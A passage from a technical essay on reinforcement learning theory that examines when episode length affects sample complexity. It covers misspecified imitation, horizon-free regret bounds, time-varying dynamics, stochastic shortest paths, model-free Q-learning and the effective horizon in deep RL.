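Language models face the same problem, because next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the state is the preceding text and the action is the next token. A small model trained to copy a larger one may be unable to represent it. Outside language, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that the error of behaviour cloning grew strongly with H in partially observable tasks, while DAgger's error grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on H in similar tasks where the policy class could represent the expert, so the paper suggests that a mismatch between the policy class and the expert may matter more than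 a shortage of data.

### What it costs to fix this

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the data contain enough information to avoid the factor of H. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares each pair of candidates on whole episodes, using a function of their likelihood ratio that lies between −1 and 1. In the button example, a single alarm counts against A by at most 1, instead of by 693 for H = 1,000. Averaged over all episodes, alarms count against A by 0.0001 and drills count against B by about 0.004, so the learner picks A at any episode length. In general, this method makes C a constant, but it requires solving a minimax problem over the whole class, which is impractical for large classes.

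The table shows what Rohatgi and colleagues prove for this method and for methods that need less computation. The computing requirements are for autoregressive linear models, which generate each token using scores that are linear in known features.

| Method | Factor C, without constants | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | (H ln W)/δ | efficient |
| Logarithmic loss on several parts of the data, then the ρ-estimator to choose among the results | H ln W | efficient |
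| Logarithmic loss mixed with the expert's known probabilities | (H ln(HK))/δ | no efficient method known |
| ρ-estimator in blocks of k steps, two possible tokens | H/k | polynomial for fixed k, but rises steeply with k |
| ρ-estimator on whole episodes | constant | impractical |

They also prove that any method that fits the policy one step at a time has a C of order H on some problem, even with unlimited data. But in their construction the best candidate's error is only 2⁻ᴴ, so multiplying it by H does no practical harm. The button example is more worrying because its errors are large enough to notice.

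Computation also limits how small C can be. No polynomial-time algorithm for autoregressive linear models can make C grow more slowly than every power of H if learning parities with noise, a standard cryptographic problem, is as hard as cryptographers believe. This doesn't rule out a factor such as √H. With two tokens and blocks of H^(1/3) steps, the block method achieves a factor of H^(2/3), but its running time grows roughly like e^(H^(2/3)).

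### Fitted transition models

Rohatgi and colleagues prove their theorems for policies and sequences. Applying them to fitted transition models is an inference, not a published theorem, but the step is short. If the environment shows red and green lights in place of the expert's button presses, and the state records all the lights so far, then A and B become two candidate transition models. A learner that fits them by maximum likelihood makes the same wrong choice.

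The optimistic algorithm of Wang and colleagues would probably fail here too. Its threshold for keeping a model, 4 ln(KN/δ), is about 52 for two models, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05. With H = 1,000 and one alarm in those episodes, A's log-likelihood is typically more than 500 below B's, so the learner discards A, the better model. This happens because the threshold is set to cover only chance differences, while A's systematic error adds up over every step.

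If realizability fails, the consequences could be worse for planning than for imitation, because a planner searches for policies with high predicted values and may find ones whose values the wrong model overestimates. They could also be milder, since planning requires only accurate average values, and a model may be wrong about details that don't affect the reward. In tabular problems, realizability always holds.

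## When does episode length matter again?

Episode length can matter again when the model class doesn't contain the true model, or when the dataset's coverage gets worse as episodes get longer. It also matters when total reward is not capped or the dynamics change during the episode. Some of the most widely used learning methods have no horizon-free guarantee even when every assumption holds.

### Rewards of up to 1 per step

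Suppose every step can pay up to 1, so that a return can be as large as H. Since regret scales with the largest possible return, as Zhang and colleagues (2022) note, MVP's bound becomes

H√(SAK) + S²AH, ignoring logarithms.

The PAC bound becomes SAH²/ε² + S²AH/ε episodes. For SA = 10 and H = 1,000, the first term is a billion if the agent may lose at most ε = 0.1 of a possible 1,000 in reward, and a thousand if it may lose up to 100.

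No algorithm can avoid these powers of H. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove lower bounds of order H√(SAK) for regret and SAH²/ε² for the number of episodes, even when the dynamics are the same at every step. In their hard problem, the agent walks down a tree of choices, and its action at the last branch leads to either a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step or a bad state that gives none. Nearly H units of reward depend on this one uncertain decision, so the problem is a bandit with rewards scaled up by about H, which is why H appears in the bounds.

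The right scale depends on what the loss means. If a factory can tolerate only one faulty part per production run, however long the run, it needs the unscaled version, and its data requirements grow with H². It doesn't need that version if it can tolerate one faulty part in a thousand. The regret bound grows by a factor equal to the largest return any policy could collect, which may be far below H. For example, if a game gives a reward of up to 1 per step but no player can score more than 5, the factor is 5.

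### Dynamics that change from step to step

Changing dynamics are a more serious problem because rescaling cannot remove the extra factor. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove this by adding a waiting state in front of the tree, where the agent may stay for up to a third of the episode. The agent then moves down the tree to a leaf and chooses an action, which leads to the good state or the bad one. The good state gives reward only after the deadline for leaving the waiting state, so waiting does not itself reduce the agent's reward.

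Every choice leads to the good state with probability 1/2, except that one action at one leaf has probability 1/2 + x at a single step. With S = 10 and A = 2, the tree has four leaves. If H = 1,200, the agent has 400 possible times to leave, so there are 400 × 4 × 2 = 3,200 combinations of time, leaf and action to test, compared with eight if the probabilities didn't depend on time.

An episode tests exactly one combination, because the agent walks down the tree only once. It spends the other steps waiting or sitting in one of the final states, where it learns nothing. The problem is therefore a bandit with N arms, where N is of order HSA, and its worst-case regret is of order √(NK), by the same argument as for the one-step benchmark. With returns rescaled to at most 1, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues obtain

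Regret(K) ≥ √(HSAK)/(48√6)

once K is at least HSA. The constant is about 1/118. For the PAC version, they prove a lower bound of order HSA ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes.

The modified MVP of Zhang and colleagues (2023) matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors. Its regret is of order √(SAHK) for returns of at most 1, and it finds an ε-optimal policy in SAH/ε² episodes, with no burn-in term. Even a simulator that can sample any state and action would not improve on this order. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured the rate SAH/ε² in 2018 for dynamics that stay the same at every step. The conjecture was wrong for that problem, but the rate is correct when the dynamics can change from step to step.

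The factor comes from the number of states. Including the step number in the state makes any problem time-homogeneous, but increases the number of states from S to HS. Substituting HS for S in MVP's original bound gives √(HSAK) + H²S²A. The leading term is already right, so the specialised analysis only has to improve the burn-in. The same reasoning suggests that if a problem has only a few sets of dynamics, such as a delivery route with rush hours and quiet hours on a known timetable, the factor should depend on the number of sets rather than on H.

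Less randomness helps here too, but only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues (2023) have a second-order bound which, for returns of at most 1, is of order

√(SAHK × Var) + SAH,

where Var is a measure of the variance. In a nearly deterministic problem the first term almost vanishes, but they show that the second is unavoidable. The agent may still have to find out what each action does in each state at each step, and in the worst case an episode settles only one of these questions. With SA = 10 and H = 1,000, that is on the order of 10,000 episodes for a problem with almost no chance in it.

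Length can also matter by giving the agent access to more states. The tree in the lower bound has to fit into the episode, and Darwiche Domingues and colleagues show that if it doesn't, S in their bounds shrinks to about A^(H/3 − 2). With four actions and a million states, this number quadruples with every three added steps until H reaches about 36, when the full bound applies. Horizon-free theorems hold S fixed, so the number of episodes needed can still rise if longer episodes let the agent reach more states.

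### Episodes that end only at a goal

Many tasks have no fixed length. A robot in a maze, for example, keeps going until it finds the exit. In a stochastic shortest path problem, every action has a cost between 0 and 1, the episode ends only when the agent reaches a goal state, and the agent tries to keep the total cost low. A bad policy may never reach the goal, so no H bounds the length of every episode.

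*Stochastic Shortest Path* (Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues, 2021) replaces episode length with two quantities. B⋆ is the optimal policy's expected total cost from the worst starting state, and T⋆ is its expected number of steps to the goal from the worst starting state. T⋆ corresponds to the horizon. Since no step costs more than 1, B⋆ is at most T⋆, but it can be much smaller.

Suppose the corridor's correct doors open only once in 10,000 tries on average, each try costs 0.0001, and the episode ends in the prize room. The best policy needs 30,000 tries on average, so T⋆ = 30,000, but they cost only B⋆ = 3. When B⋆ is at least 1, every algorithm has a regret of order B⋆√(SAK) on some problem. Tarbouriech and colleagues' algorithm, EB-SSP, achieves

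B⋆√(SAK) + B⋆S²A,

with T⋆ appearing only in logarithms, if it knows B⋆ and all costs are positive. With three rooms and two doors in each, the burn-in term is 54. If the algorithm has to find out B⋆ for itself, the burn-in term becomes B⋆³S³A, or 1,458. The burn-in term of an earlier algorithm that also knew B⋆ was T⋆^1.5·S²A, which is about 94 million here.

EB-SSP resembles MVP, but it subtracts its bonus from costs instead of adding it to rewards. Planning is also harder, because there is no last step to work backwards from, and the calculation may not converge if some actions in the estimated model appear never to lead to the goal. EB-SSP therefore gives every action in every state a small artificial chance of jumping straight to the goal, so that every policy eventually reaches it in the altered model. It reduces this chance as data come in.

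Episode length matters again when the agent can loop at no cost and cannot guess how long the task should take. If waiting costs nothing, a plan to wait forever appears to have a low cost, although it never reaches the goal. The remedy is to pretend that each step has a tiny extra cost η. This raises the best policy's cost per episode by up to ηT⋆, so choosing η well requires a rough estimate of T⋆. The estimate may be too low by a constant factor or too high by a fixed power. Without one, the agent's regret bound has an extra term, which is T⋆ divided by a power of K if the agent knows K, and T⋆ if it doesn't.

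Low regret is also less useful in this setting because, as Tarbouriech and colleagues note, the usual conversion to a PAC guarantee may fail. With a fixed horizon, a badly chosen policy can lose at most the maximum return. Here, a bad policy may never reach the goal, and one such policy is enough to make the average cost infinite.

### What it takes to play an episode

All the horizon-free bounds count episodes, so the number of steps still grows with episode length. MVP's bound for the original corridor is 1,500 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 1.5 million steps if H = 1,000 and 1.5 billion if H = 1,000,000. A robot that carries out 50 commands per second would take about eight hours in the first case and nearly a year in the second.

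Whether a larger H matters depends on why the episode has more steps. If an engineer raises the robot's control rate from 50 to 500 commands per second, H grows tenfold but each attempt still takes twenty seconds, so the number of episodes is the right measure. It is also the right measure if the main expense is resetting the task or having someone supervise it. If the task itself is longer, the total running time grows in proportion to H, even if the number of episodes stays the same.

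Longer episodes also take longer to plan, because MVP works backwards through all H steps. Even the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, whose regret bound contains no H, plans step by step through nearly the whole episode. Over a million episodes in the corridor, raising H from 1,000 to a million raises MVP's total planning from at most 15 million multiplications to at most 20 billion. That is still small compared with the trillion steps the agent has to play. The bottleneck in tabular problems is therefore playing the episodes, though for general model classes it may be planning.

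### Learning values without a model

MVP and its successors estimate transition probabilities and then plan. Model-free methods skip the estimate. The best known is Q-learning, which stores one value for each state, action and step, and adjusts it slightly after every transition. An optimistic version, which Jin and colleagues analysed in 2018, uses the update

Qₕ(s, a) ← (1 − η)Qₕ(s, a) + η[r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bonus],

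with η = (H + 1)/(H + t) on the tth visit. It needs memory for SAH numbers, while a model of changing dynamics has S²AH.

The weight η shows why long episodes are a problem. An ordinary average would give the tth observation a weight of 1/t, but Q-learning has to give recent observations more weight than that. It used its early observations with inaccurate values of Vₕ₊₁, and it doesn't store the transitions it would need to redo the calculation. With H = 1,000, the millionth observation gets a weight of about 0.001, a thousand times its weight in an ordinary average, and the resulting estimate is about as precise as an average of 2,000 observations. Giving old data so little weight multiplies the error by about √H. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues' regret bound of H√(SAK), for returns of at most 1, is √H times the lower bound for changing dynamics.

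Later algorithms recover this factor by splitting the value function into two parts. One is a reference function, which stops changing after a while, so the learner can average it over far more of the data. The other is the difference between the current values and the reference, which is small, so a less precise average is enough. UCB-Advantage (2020) was the first algorithm of this kind to match the lower bound, but only after a very large number of episodes. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) gives the best regret bound so far for a model-free method. Its algorithm, Q-EarlySettled-LowCost, also changes its policy only a logarithmic number of times.

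Their bound is √(H²SAT), where T is the number of steps and each reward is at most 1. If returns are instead scaled to at most 1, the bound over K episodes is √(SAHK), the best possible order when dynamics change from step to step. The table shows how many episodes various algorithms need before their bounds reach that order, for S = 10 and A = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Learns a model | Optimal once K exceeds | H = 10 | H = 1,000 |
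|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | yes | S³AH³ | 5 million | 5 trillion |
| MVP (2020) | yes | S³AH | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Modified MVP (2023) | yes | no threshold | immediately | immediately |
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | no | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 6 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Q-EarlySettled-LowCost (2025) | no | SAH⁹ | 50 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Model-free methods now match model-based ones in the leading term, but their burn-in grows much faster with H. These are upper bounds, so Q-learning may do much better in practice.

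None of these algorithms has a horizon-free bound. They keep separate values for each step and learn nothing about step 300 from a transition at step 3, so the factor of √H remains even if the dynamics never change. When Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced MVP, they listed as an open problem whether any model-free algorithm could have a leading term of √(SAK). The problem still appears to be open. The horizon-free algorithms that Zhou and colleagues compared in July 2026 all estimate transition probabilities, and in November Chen and colleagues described whether model-free methods can be statistically optimal in every regime without losing their memory advantage as an important open question.

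For linear MDPs whose dynamics stay the same from step to step, *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) lists as an open question whether a computationally efficient algorithm can have horizon-free regret. It is also unknown whether the horizon-free bound can be made to shrink with the variance.

### Why long tasks still defeat neural networks

Long horizons are often hard in experiments with neural networks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline methods on simulated tasks such as rearranging several cubes with a robot arm, solving button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Their datasets had up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual number in this field. Several standard methods plateaued far below full success, no matter how much data they got.

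Park and colleagues attribute the problem to the horizon. Most of these methods learn values much as Q-learning does, by fitting a network to the reward plus the network's own estimate at the next state. If each fit is off by 0.001 in the same direction, a value that depends on 1,000 fits is off by 1. Adding up the recorded rewards over 50 steps before using the estimate reduces the 1,000 fits to 20 and the error to 0.02. Park and colleagues found that reducing the number of fits this way helped considerably, as did splitting the policy into one part that sets nearby subgoals and another that reaches them. Their method, SHARSA, does both and scaled best.

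This does not contradict the horizon-free theorems. MVP's errors come only from averaging random transitions, whereas a network's errors may also come from imperfect training or from values it cannot represent. These additional errors can all have the same sign, so that they add up in proportion to H, and a billion more transitions may not remove them. The offline theorem of Wang and colleagues also assumes coverage, realizability and an exact search for the policy with the highest worst-case value. The methods in these experiments don't perform that search, and nobody can check coverage or realizability for a humanoid in a maze.

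Exploration is another difference. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, collected 155 deterministic problems from common benchmarks, including Atari games, and computed the full transition table for each. They then compared theoretical bounds with the number of steps needed by two popular algorithms, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and PPO (which adjusts a policy directly). Earlier bounds were poor predictors of success and failure. A better predictor was whether the actions that look best when the agent acts randomly afterwards are also the best overall.

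They turned this observation into a measure called the effective horizon. Suppose an agent chooses each action by trying every sequence of k actions, following each with random play in m episodes, and taking the first action of the sequence that did best. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which this works, and the number of episodes needed is about H times A raised to the effective horizon. A long game can have a short effective horizon if the results of random play help the agent identify good actions.

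Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row, and one wrong press ends the episode. Pressing at random opens it about once in a million episodes, so the effective horizon is about 20. If the lock gave a reward of 1/20 for each correct press and let the agent continue after a mistake, the agent would only need to look one step ahead. Both versions have 20 steps and a return of at most 1.

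An agent that records what each button did at each position, and always goes back to try an untested one, opens the first lock within 21 attempts. Optimism leads MVP to explore this deliberately, but DQN and PPO usually rely on random variation in their actions. The data they need can therefore grow exponentially with the length of a task that is easy for a tabular learner. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues extend the analysis to problems that involve chance. They study an algorithm that explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead, using regression to generalise across states. Their bound on the data it needs is exponential only in the effective horizon.
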